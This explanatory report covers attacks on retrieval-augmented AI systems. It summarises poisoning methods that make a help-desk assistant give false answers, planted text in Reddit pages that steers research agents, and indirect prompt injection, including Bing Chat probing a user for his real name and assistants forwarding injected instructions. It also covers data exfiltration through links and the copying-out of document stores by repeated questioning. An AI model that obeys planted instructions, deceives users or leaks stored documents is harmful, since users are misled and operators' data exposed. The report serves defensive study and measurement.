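# Adversarial attacks and model drift in deployed retrieval-based AI systems, and how well pre-deployment hardening holds

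## How a retrieval-based AI system works and what changes after release

A retrieval-based AI system finds documents relevant to a user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Without retrieval, a language model can use only what it learned in training. With retrieval, it can answer from a company's private files, and its operator can update its information by changing the files instead of retraining the model.

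A retrieval-based system's answers depend on text that people keep writing after its release. Some of those people may be adversarial attackers, who plant text to mislead the system or probe it for weaknesses. Drift is change that happens without such intent, as when policies change, customers ask about new products, or a supplier replaces a model. Developers try to reduce both risks before release through hardening, which means testing the system for weaknesses and adding defences against those they find.

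### One question through the system

Suppose a company that sells home routers runs a help-desk assistant. Its document store, the collection of texts the assistant can search, holds 100,000 passages from product manuals, policy pages, old support e-mails and a few outside websites. A customer asks how long she has to return a router. The correct answer is 30 days.

Most of the work happens before the user asks a question. Developers split each document into passages; Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Passage length is a compromise. Mu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that a long passage can obscure its main point, while a short one can lose its meaning. A passage that is too short might include the words "within 30 days" but not the name of the product they apply to. An embedding model then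 converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system stores these embeddings in an index.

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too, and the retriever scores the passages against it. A common score is the inner product

s(q,d) = f(q)·f(d),

where q is the question, d a passage and f the embedding model. To compute it, the retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the returns policy has (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on resetting passwords, at (0, 1), scores 0.6 and ranks lower. Lewis and colleagues used one embedding model for questions and another for passages, and other systems measure closeness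 a little differently, but the principle is the same. Comparing the question with every passage would be slow in a large store, so *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes approximate search methods that handle millions of documents without scoring each one. Some systems add a second, slower model, a re-ranker, which puts the best candidates into a finer order.

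The language model receives the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. The help desk uses k = 5, one of the two values Lewis and colleagues used to train their system. Of the 100,000 passages in the store, the other 99,995 have no influence on this answer. A passage can therefore affect an answer by scoring in the top five for a single question, even if it is unlike the rest of the store. The formula for s(q,d) does not include a passage's truth, date or author, so a developer who wants any of these to count has to add it.

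In the last step, the system combines the developer's instructions, the five passages and the customer's question into a prompt, and the model writes its answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this step, the uncertain origin of the retrieved text and its placement in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. The model also keeps what it learned in training. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A wrong answer from the help desk can therefore come from the store, the ranking or the model itself.

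### Who can write where

In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) divide the targets of an attack into the document store, the retriever and the language model, and describe the store as particularly exposed. For the help desk, it is also useful to ask who can change each input.

| Input | Who can change it | How the change gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and policy pages | Staff | They edit the company's internal site |
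| Archive of support e-mails | Customers and staff | Each message to the help desk becomes one or more passages |
| Copied web pages | Anyone who can post on those sites | The system copies the pages again every night |
| The question | Customers | They type it |
| Developer's instructions | The company's developers | They publish a new version |
| Embedding model and language model | The model supplier | It releases an update or withdraws an old version |

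A company is likely to overlook the second and third rows. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) contrasts systems that read user-generated web pages with the more usual kind of store, where the operator knows the sources in advance and limits who can write to it. The help desk resembles the usual kind because only staff have accounts on the internal site, but a customer without an account can still add text to the archive by sending an e-mail. Once the message is archived, the retriever scores it by the same formula as the official returns policy.

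Two kinds of attack use this route. In poisoning, an attacker adds or edits documents so that the system gives the answers they want. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the system will read, so that the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 studies by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. That point was the content of the store in 42 of the 64 papers about attacks, but in only four of the 56 about defences. These counts don't measure how often real attackers use each route, but they suggest that researchers have done much more to show how bad text gets into the store than to keep it out.

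### What release changes

Before release, the developers decide what is in the retrieval store, who asks the questions and which models run. After release, they share control over all three with others.

The store can still be edited after release, by design. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their store was "human-writable". They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the copy that matched the year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2016 copy, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. That figure is a worst case, because every office on the list had changed hands, but it shows how closely the answers follow the store, whether somebody has updated it, neglected it or tampered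 with it.

Release also lets outsiders try as often as they like. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models working as agents (systems that use tools, write code or operate a computer). About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was compromised at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates probably overstate an outsider's chances, because the attackers could see the whole conversation, which a customer writing to a help desk could not. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge built around an e-mail assistant, the teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier and 506 times against a language model acting as judge. The counts varied widely, with standard deviations larger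 than the averages, and they exclude teams that never succeeded. Whether an attacker could send 500 strange e-mails to a real help desk unnoticed depends on whether anyone monitors the mailbox.

Finally, suppliers replace components. The inner product is meaningful only if both lists of numbers come from the same generation of embedding models, so an operator who changes the passage model must embed the entire store again. Lewis and colleagues found this burdensome enough that they kept their passage model fixed and trained only the question model. A company that rents its models may not be able to keep the passage model fixed.

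A user cannot tell from a wrong answer whether an attack or drift caused it, because the two differ in intent. Suppose the assistant tells the customer she has 90 days to return her router. Another customer, hoping for a late refund, may have sent the help desk several messages that give the period as 90 days and are written to rank highly for this question. Or the period may have been 90 days until last spring, and nobody deleted the old policy page. In both cases a passage with the wrong number reaches the top five and the model repeats it. The company can tell the two cases apart only by checking which passages the system retrieved and where they came from. The same answer can also appear when no passage has changed, if the supplier updates the embedding model and the current policy slips from third place to sixth, behind an old e-mail.

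The distinction matters when the company repairs the fault. Deleting the old page solves the problem with that page, but an attacker whose planted messages are deleted can write new ones, knowing that the last set worked for a while. An attacker also chooses which question the system gets wrong, whereas drift affects whichever questions rely on outdated documents. An average error rate may therefore measure drift quite well but miss an attack on the one question that somebody cares about.

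### How testers count failures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and it means little without knowing what is being counted. Suppose testers choose 20 help-desk questions and send ten attacking e-mails for each. Ten of the 200 e-mails work, and they cover four of the questions. The success rate is 5% per e-mail but 20% per question, if a question counts as a success when at least one of its ten e-mails works.

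The gap grows with the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a published comparison of two jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, while the other scored 31% with one attempt at each. A method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed on 98% of requests if given 392 attempts at each.

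Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula for independent attempts would give about 38% within ten and over 99% within 100. Probably some scenarios are easy and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts on the hard ones rarely help. Newer models start from a lower rate, but it still climbs with more attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), on Schneier on Security, quotes results in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rate over repeated attempts is the relevant one for a help desk that anyone can write to.

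A person or program also has to judge whether each attack worked, and this judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is tα + e(1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. The measured rate can be even more misleading for safe systems. If α is 1%, t is 90% and e is 2%, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and most of the reported successes are actually failures. Xu and colleagues add that studies of retrieval-based systems assume attackers with different targets, budgets and access, so their headline rates should not be ranked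 against each other.

Filters need their own measures. A filter gives each passage a suspicion score and blocks those that reach a threshold. Suppose 100 of the help desk's 100,000 passages are planted, and a filter sorts the store as follows.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless passages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The miss rate is the share of planted passages that the filter lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless passages that it removes, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Because planted passages are rare, only 90 of the 1,089 blocked passages, about 8%, are planted, so staff who review them will mostly be reading harmless text. The ten misses also matter, because five planted passages on the same question would fill every place in the top five. Lowering the threshold might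 cut the misses to two but raise the false positives to 5%, or 4,995 harmless passages. Since the threshold sets the balance between the two errors, a report that gives only one of them is incomplete.

To compare filters without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a filter scores a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower is worse than chance. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites results for a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Its AUROC was 0.25 on one collection of questions and 0.12 on another. The attackers had used a language model to write the planted passages, which read so smoothly that the filter usually scored the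 harmless text as more suspicious. A filter with a high AUROC may still work poorly in practice, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too much for a working help desk.

### What a passed test promises

Hardening usually includes red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The developers add defences, run the attacks again and release the system if the attack success rate has fallen far enough. The result applies only to the attacks that the testers tried and to the system as it was when they tested it.

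Mohanty and colleagues' defence shows how much depends on the first half of that promise. Its three layers screen documents on entry, re-rank them after retrieval and compare the answers of several language models. In a store of 2.68 million passages, it cut the success rate of a static attack, one fixed in advance, from 79% to 1%. When the researchers tried an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence it faces, the success rate rose to 62%. The same adapted documents succeeded 56% of the time against a system with no defence, so the three layers gave no protection against them. Neither the store nor the models had drifted between the two tests. The 1% figure was accurate for the static attack, but a determined attacker would have no reason to keep using that attack.

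Pre-deployment test results become less reliable after release even if no one attacks the system. A help desk's document store takes in new e-mails every day, its customers will ask about routers that did not exist when the red team tested the system, and its supplier may retire a model that the tests relied on. The company needs to know how long its test results remain informative about the system its customers are using, and which of these changes should require new tests.

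## Planted documents that change the answer

Suppose an attacker wants the help desk to promise 90 days for returns when the policy allows 30, and plants a false text in the document store. The retriever must rank that text among the top five for the customer's question, and the model must then answer "90 days" even if the official policy is in the same prompt. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they design an attack to meet both. Later researchers usually compare their work with this attack.

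### One text in two parts

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add texts to the store but cannot read the rest of it or put questions to the system's language model. The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, chooses a false answer Rᵢ for each, and plants N texts per question. If D is the original store and Γ the set of planted texts, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ].

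Here E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k documents that the retriever picks from the enlarged store, and 1[...] equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate per question.

An attacker without access to the model cannot solve this directly, and even with access, solving it would take a lot of computation. So Zou and colleagues handle the two conditions one at a time. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would rank very high but give the model no answer to copy. They therefore join two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where S lifts the text into the top-k and I supplies the false answer.

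The attacker first produces I by having a language model draft a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives the draft to a model as its only context, and asks for another draft if the model doesn't give the false answer. On average this took between one and three drafts.

The choice of S depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box variant the attacker knows nothing about it, so S is simply the target question, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box variant the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a freely downloadable one. The attacker then looks for

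S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)),

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and texts, and Sim is the similarity score. The search starts from the question and swaps in words that raise the score. It takes about 26 seconds per text and tends to leave a string of odd words at the front, whereas the black-box variant needs almost no computation.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. On one collection of questions, texts with only S filled the top five every time but produced the false answer for just 3% of questions. Texts with only I produced it for 69%, and texts with both parts for 97%. On another collection, texts with only I produced the false answer every time. An attacker can therefore succeed with a false statement on the right topic, without any technical work on the retriever.

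### The 90% figure

The main experiment used three public question collections. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one page, and MS-MARCO comes from Bing searches. Their document stores held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, respectively. From each collection, the researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in a system with k = 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions. Across eight language models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The white-box variant did no better overall, probably because the plain question already ranked so well.

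A larger store gave no protection against the black-box attack. When Zou and colleagues repeated it on a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, it still succeeded on at least 94% of the questions from each collection.

After the black-box attack, the researchers also asked the system 1,000 questions unrelated to the ones it targeted. The system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An average error rate can therefore miss such an attack.

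### One, three or five places

Allowing five planted texts when k = 5 is generous to the attacker, since they can fill the entire top five. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts given to the model were planted. The ranges below cover all three collections and both variants of the attack.

| Planted texts in the top five | Other texts | Questions answered with the false answer |
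|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 35–54% |
| 2 | 3 | 56–76% |
| 3 | 2 | 75–91% |
| 4 | 1 | 87–93% |
| 5 | 0 | 93–100% |

Suppose an attacker gets one message into the help desk's top five results for the returns question. If the help desk behaved like these systems, it would promise 90 days roughly four or five times in ten. With three planted messages the attacker would usually succeed, and with five the model would have only planted messages to draw on. In these systems, a few attacks failed even when all five texts were planted, because some of the texts also mentioned the correct answer and the model chose it.

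One planted text out of five can prevail so often because the other four rarely all support the correct answer. For the returns question, they might be the official policy, a page on delivery times, the warranty terms and an old e-mail about a broken aerial. Only the policy gives the return period, so the planted message competes with a single passage. These rates come from encyclopaedia and web-search questions and from models current in 2023, so they show how the odds shift with each extra place but do not predict the rate for a present-day help desk.

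### Fewer texts or more questions

At five texts per question, an attack on 2,000 questions would need 10,000 planted texts, which somebody would probably notice in a store of 100,000 passages. Later attacks reduce this number in two ways.

One way is to make each text more persuasive. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks including CorruptRAG. Each CorruptRAG text names both the correct answer and the false one, presumably so that a correct passage elsewhere in the top five carries less weight. In a refined version, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the text to read like ordinary reference material.

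The other way is to make each text serve several questions. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, first sort the target questions into groups of similar meaning, using the retriever's own embeddings. They then write one text for each group C and adjust its first part, S, to maximise the average similarity

(1/|C|) Σ Sim(f(S ⊕ I), f(q)), summed over the questions q in C.

The resulting text has an embedding near the middle of its group, so it ranks highly for most of the group's questions. The groups need to be about the same size. A standard clustering method produced two groups with 54 questions between them, and their texts worked on only 52% of the questions. Balanced groups raised the success rate on Natural Questions from 70% to 82%.

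The abstract of *UniC-RAG* reports a success rate above 90% for 100 planted texts against as many as 2,000 questions. With 500 questions and k = 5, the attack succeeded on 91% of questions from HotpotQA, 82% from Natural Questions and 73% from MS-MARCO, and on 68% in a store of 47.8 million Wikipedia passages. The tests with more questions used HotpotQA, where the attack succeeded most often, so the abstract's figure is a best case.

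UniC-RAG's breadth also has drawbacks. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters, which PoisonedRAG's black-box variant does not require. The planted text instructs the model instead of stating a false fact, and every question gets the same output, such as a link to a malicious website or a refusal to answer. An attacker could use it to send most of the help desk's customers to a fake login page, but not to give one customer a false return period of 90 days and another a false price. The company would also be more likely to notice hundreds of customers receiving the same strange link than a single wrong return period.

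The two designs respond differently when a system retrieves more passages (a higher k). At k = 50, PoisonedRAG's five texts make up only a tenth of what the model reads, and Zou and colleagues found that black-box success on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Geng and colleagues found that their attack generally became stronger at k = 30 to 50, because a longer list can include more planted texts, all of which are written to produce the same output.

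### What happens to the rates in a common test

Researchers usually test their own attack on a system they set up themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead tested 13 attacks with one procedure, the RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular answer and six to make the system refuse. The researchers ran every attack against the same retriever and, by default, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

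PoisonedRAG's black-box variant succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions under these conditions, well below the original 97%. The researchers used the original code but could not use PaLM 2, which Google had withdrawn. They traced part of the gap to the model that writes the false passages. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write one that passed the attacker's own test, and success was about 20% higher with GPT-4.1. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's model as well as the defender's, and can rise or fall as either side changes models. Some attacks did much worse. Phantom, which is meant to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen word, never succeeded on Natural Questions, although Zhang and colleagues followed the published method.

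The larger fall came when they changed the store. They made two expanded versions of each of five standard datasets. For every target question, the medium version adds five passages that support the correct answer, and the large version adds 30. Each new passage begins with the question.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG (black-box): standard / medium / large | CorruptRAG-AK: standard / medium / large |
|---|---|---|
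| Natural Questions | 62% / 11% / 3% | 88% / 50% / 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% / 20% / 5% | 99% / 47% / 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% / 30% / 8% | 96% / 66% / 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% / 35% / 11% | 91% / 48% / 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% / 21% / 4% | 96% / 65% / 33% |

The added passages work against both of the attacker's conditions. In the original Natural Questions store, only one correct passage reached the top five for most questions, which left plenty of room for planted ones. The new passages rank as well as the planted texts and push many of them out. Any planted texts that still get in must compete with several passages that agree with one another. On the medium version of Natural Questions, the retriever returned CorruptRAG-AK's texts slightly less reliably than PoisonedRAG's, yet CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more than four times as often, so its advantage must come from what happens after retrieval.

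These results shouldn't reassure an operator too much. The added passages open with the exact question, as the attacker's do, and the researchers wrote them for the specific questions under attack, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance. The help desk could do something similar for common questions by publishing answers under headings that match what customers ask. But for a question about one setting on a discontinued router, the document store may hold only one relevant passage, and the standard datasets are the better guide in that case. Repetition also makes the documents harder to maintain. If 30 pages give the return period, the company has to correct all 30 when it changes.

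Zhang and colleagues also found systems easier to attack when the retriever used the inner product than when it used cosine similarity, especially if the attacker had the retriever's parameters. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of the two embeddings, so only their directions affect the score. In the earlier example, the returns policy at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against the question at (0.8, 0.6) under either formula. A planted text at (1.2, 1.6) points in the same direction as the policy but is twice as long, so it scores 1.92 with the inner product and still 0.96 with cosine similarity.

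More elaborate systems mostly remained vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues took planted texts written for a simple system and tested them on systems that follow several search paths or alternate between searching and writing. Many of these systems still gave the false answer because they also write from what they retrieve. Systems that retrieve pairs of images and text were also vulnerable, as were agents that look up past solutions in memory. Zou and colleagues earlier measured attack success rates of 52% to 72% against an agent that searches repeatedly before it answers.

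Two designs resisted the planted texts better. FLARE, which retrieves only when it needs to, often skipped the search and so didn't retrieve the planted text. That helps with general knowledge, but the help desk's model did not learn the company's returns policy in training and would have to look it up. Systems for longer conversations also did better, because they rewrite the user's latest question before searching, and the planted texts matched the original wording. In both cases the attacker had prepared the texts for a different kind of system, so neither result shows how well an adaptive attack could work.

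### Pages that anyone can edit

All of these experiments assume that the attacker can add text to the store, which is often true on the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a 2026 preprint from Cornell Tech, examines agents that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms with user-supplied content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Reddit accounted for more than half of these pages in each case.

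The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons. PoisonedRAG's black-box variant relies on the attacker knowing roughly how the user will phrase the question. Here the attacker only has to find a page that the agents retrieve repeatedly and add a comment to it.

The researchers used software that sat between each agent and its search service. When a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added a recommendation for a fictional product, so the researchers posted nothing on the web. The recommendation was about 13 words long and came at the end of a search-engine snippet of about 25 words. The agent saw this text only if the page appeared, so the chance that a report names the product again depends on the two conditions. It is the chance that the agent retrieves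 the page multiplied by the chance that it then repeats the claim.

| Agent | Retrieved the page | Named the product once it had retrieved the page | Named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

Press coverage such as Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* gives the range in the third column, 38% to 51%. The last column shows a user's actual risk of reading the false recommendation. Adding the text to three pages instead of one raised that risk to between 33% and 46%.

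The differences between agents may come from their design. Co-STORM copies every snippet it retrieves into its notes, while OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to each part of its report. Results also varied by product. After retrieving the page, the agents named a fictional roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports but a fictional cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that language models treat unknown currencies more cautiously. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, with about 130 planted words at the end and three pages targeted, they still named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs.

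Several of the study's design choices make these rates higher than a real attacker should expect. The researchers picked topics where user-written pages were likely to appear, and they selected target pages from records of each agent's own searches. They did not test whether moderators would remove a planted comment or how long a search engine would take to index it. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model might repeat fewer of the claims. However, the planted text always came at the end of the page or snippet, which is the worst place for an attacker. A further test used a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 22% of these questions and recommended a non-existent compound for 10%.

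The researchers also did not attack any commercial product, since that would have meant planting false text on the live web. Instead, they put the same 176 questions to two such products and counted the citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) from OpenAI Deep Research. This suggests that Gemini is more exposed to attacks through such pages, though it does not show that an attack would work on either product. A low count does not prove that a product is safe, because an agent can read a page without citing it.

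The study tried three kinds of defence. The bluntest is to block the main user-content platforms, which prevents attacks through them but also removes honest advice. On Co-STORM, the only agent tested this way, blocking reduced the average number of sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and lowered an automated grader's score for the reports from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The abstract calls this a loss of quality, though the score fell by less than 1%. The researchers argue that the grader mostly measures how well the language model writes and would barely reflect a lack of first-hand experience. They may be right, but then the score doesn't show how much quality was lost.

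A finer approach is to screen each retrieved text. Using a language model for this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it checked only user-written pages, and 33% to 61% if it checked everything. The researchers did not measure how many planted texts this check would catch or how it would affect the reports, but they warn that it could discard genuine advice that mentions a brand. They did test perplexity-based filters, which need less computation, but these again tended to flag the honest posts instead of the planted text.

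The last defence compares the finished report with one written without the attack. This removes no sources, so it does not directly reduce quality, but it did not work. A successful attack changes a sentence or two, and the attacked reports resembled their clean versions more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. An operator whose sources already contain planted text also has no sure way to produce a clean report for comparison.

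## Planted instructions, leaked documents and blocked answers

In indirect prompt injection, the planted text gives the model an instruction, whereas most of the planted texts described so far make false claims. For example, a customer's e-mail to the help desk might include a sentence asking the model to send anyone with a returns question to a certain website. If the retriever picks that e-mail, the sentence reaches the model in the same prompt as the company's own instructions.

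The attack works because the model processes the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer can put labels around the passages to mark them as reference material, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it won't follow an instruction inside them.

### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when it usually meant users typing instructions to override a developer's. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied instructions that someone other than the user plants where the system will retrieve them. They built test applications around OpenAI models, with mock tools for searching, reading web pages, handling e-mail and storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page a user had open in the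 browser. The researchers kept web pages on their own computer and hid instructions in the pages' code, where a person reading the page would not see them.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it complied when similar text arrived through a page. In most cases, the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. The attacker often had to supply only a goal. In one test, the goal was to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked a researcher posing as a journalist about his work and whether he used a pen name, then tried to persuade him to open a link.

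These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often the attacks would work. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective in larger programs. The 3% success rate in the public competition described earlier is a better guide to how often attacks succeed.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which has affected websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

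In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in it that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give it less weight or try to detect attacks, but all these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

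In the NCSC article, David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

This is partly a prediction about a changing technology, and models differ in how easily they are fooled. Some recent models, such as Claude Opus 5, are rarely fooled by a single attempt, and developers can train models to resist injection, but they cannot guarantee that a model will resist every attack. A parameterised query blocks any SQL a visitor might type into that field, including attacks nobody has thought of, while a model that resisted a thousand planted instructions may follow the next one. David C therefore advises developers to limit the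 damage a successful injection can do, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### How the damage depends on the system's powers

If the help desk can only write answers, an injection can only corrupt what the customer reads, but that can still be serious. Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results and tell a user that he had won a gift card and had to verify his account to claim it. Customers may trust such a message more from a company's own assistant than from an unknown sender.

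Access to private files puts more at risk, but an attacker who is not in the conversation also needs a way to get the information out. The obvious way is to have the system send an e-mail. The model can also write a customer's name into the address of a link, and the attacker's server records the name when somebody opens it. If the system can fetch web pages itself, nobody needs to open the link. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined planted text, access to private files and a way to send data out in a commercial product.

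A system that can take actions may also spread the attack. In one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications, an assistant read an e-mail with planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the instructions to them, so other assistants might read them too. In another, the model saved part of the planted text in its long-term notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until a user asked it to read its notes, and then it started following the instructions again.

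According to David C, developers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. The NCSC article recommends a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The help desk could then read a customer's e-mail but could not issue a refund based on it, since customers cannot issue refunds to themselves. The rule is hard to apply to an assistant whose job is to read outsiders' messages and act on them.

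### Copying out the store through questions

An attacker can steal from the document store without planting anything in it. In knowledge extraction, the attacker is a user who asks questions and saves the answers. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, write the question in round t as

Qᵗ = concat(Iᵗ, C),

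where Iᵗ is text that steers the retriever towards certain passages and C is a command to reproduce them. The command can stay the same throughout. The steering text has to change, or the retriever will keep returning the same five passages.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) automates these changes. Its program first sends the system an arbitrary piece of web text and saves any passages that the system copies into its answer. It then turns a stolen passage into new questions by replacing words until each question's embedding is far from those of the original passage and the other questions made from it. The program makes several questions at different distances, sends the most distant ones first and repeats the process with each newly stolen passage. It measures distance with an embedding model on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker only needs to ask the system questions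 and read its answers.

The researchers attacked five systems, each with a store of 1,000 documents, and allowed 2,000 questions for three of them and 1,000 for the other two. The attack recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of the documents in each store, and took 208 to 997 questions to recover half of them. Some of the copies may have been incomplete, because a document counted as recovered if its copy scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much text two documents share in the same order.

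If the number of questions grew in proportion to the size of the store, copying half of the help desk's 100,000 passages would take roughly 21,000 to 100,000 questions. A company that monitors its traffic should notice that many questions, but an attacker who wants only the e-mails about one customer would need far fewer.

All five systems used open models with at most eight billion parameters, and more capable models may leak more. Qi and colleagues found that when the question contained an explicit command, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more faithfully than two small open models did. They attribute this to the OpenAI models' greater ability to follow instructions.

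Filters gave uneven protection. Coşğun and colleagues added Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, which checked both the full prompt and the answer. It blocked between 1% and 41% of the attack's questions, depending on the system, and the attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents. Qi and colleagues tried a more specific filter, a language model used to detect questions that attempt extraction. It stopped most questions from five of their six attacks. The exception, IKEA, uses ordinary-looking questions with no command to copy text. It collects the paraphrased answers, which reveal less of the original text.

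Another defence drops any passage whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. This works best against attacks whose questions resemble nothing in the store. DGEA, for example, picks an embedding far from everything it has already stolen and assembles words to match it. With the defence, the share of returned passages that were distinct documents the attack sought fell from 61% to 24% for DGEA, but rose from 25% to 31% for IKEA. This share can rise when the filter removes repeats. Thresholds of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but they also removed many passages that honest users needed.

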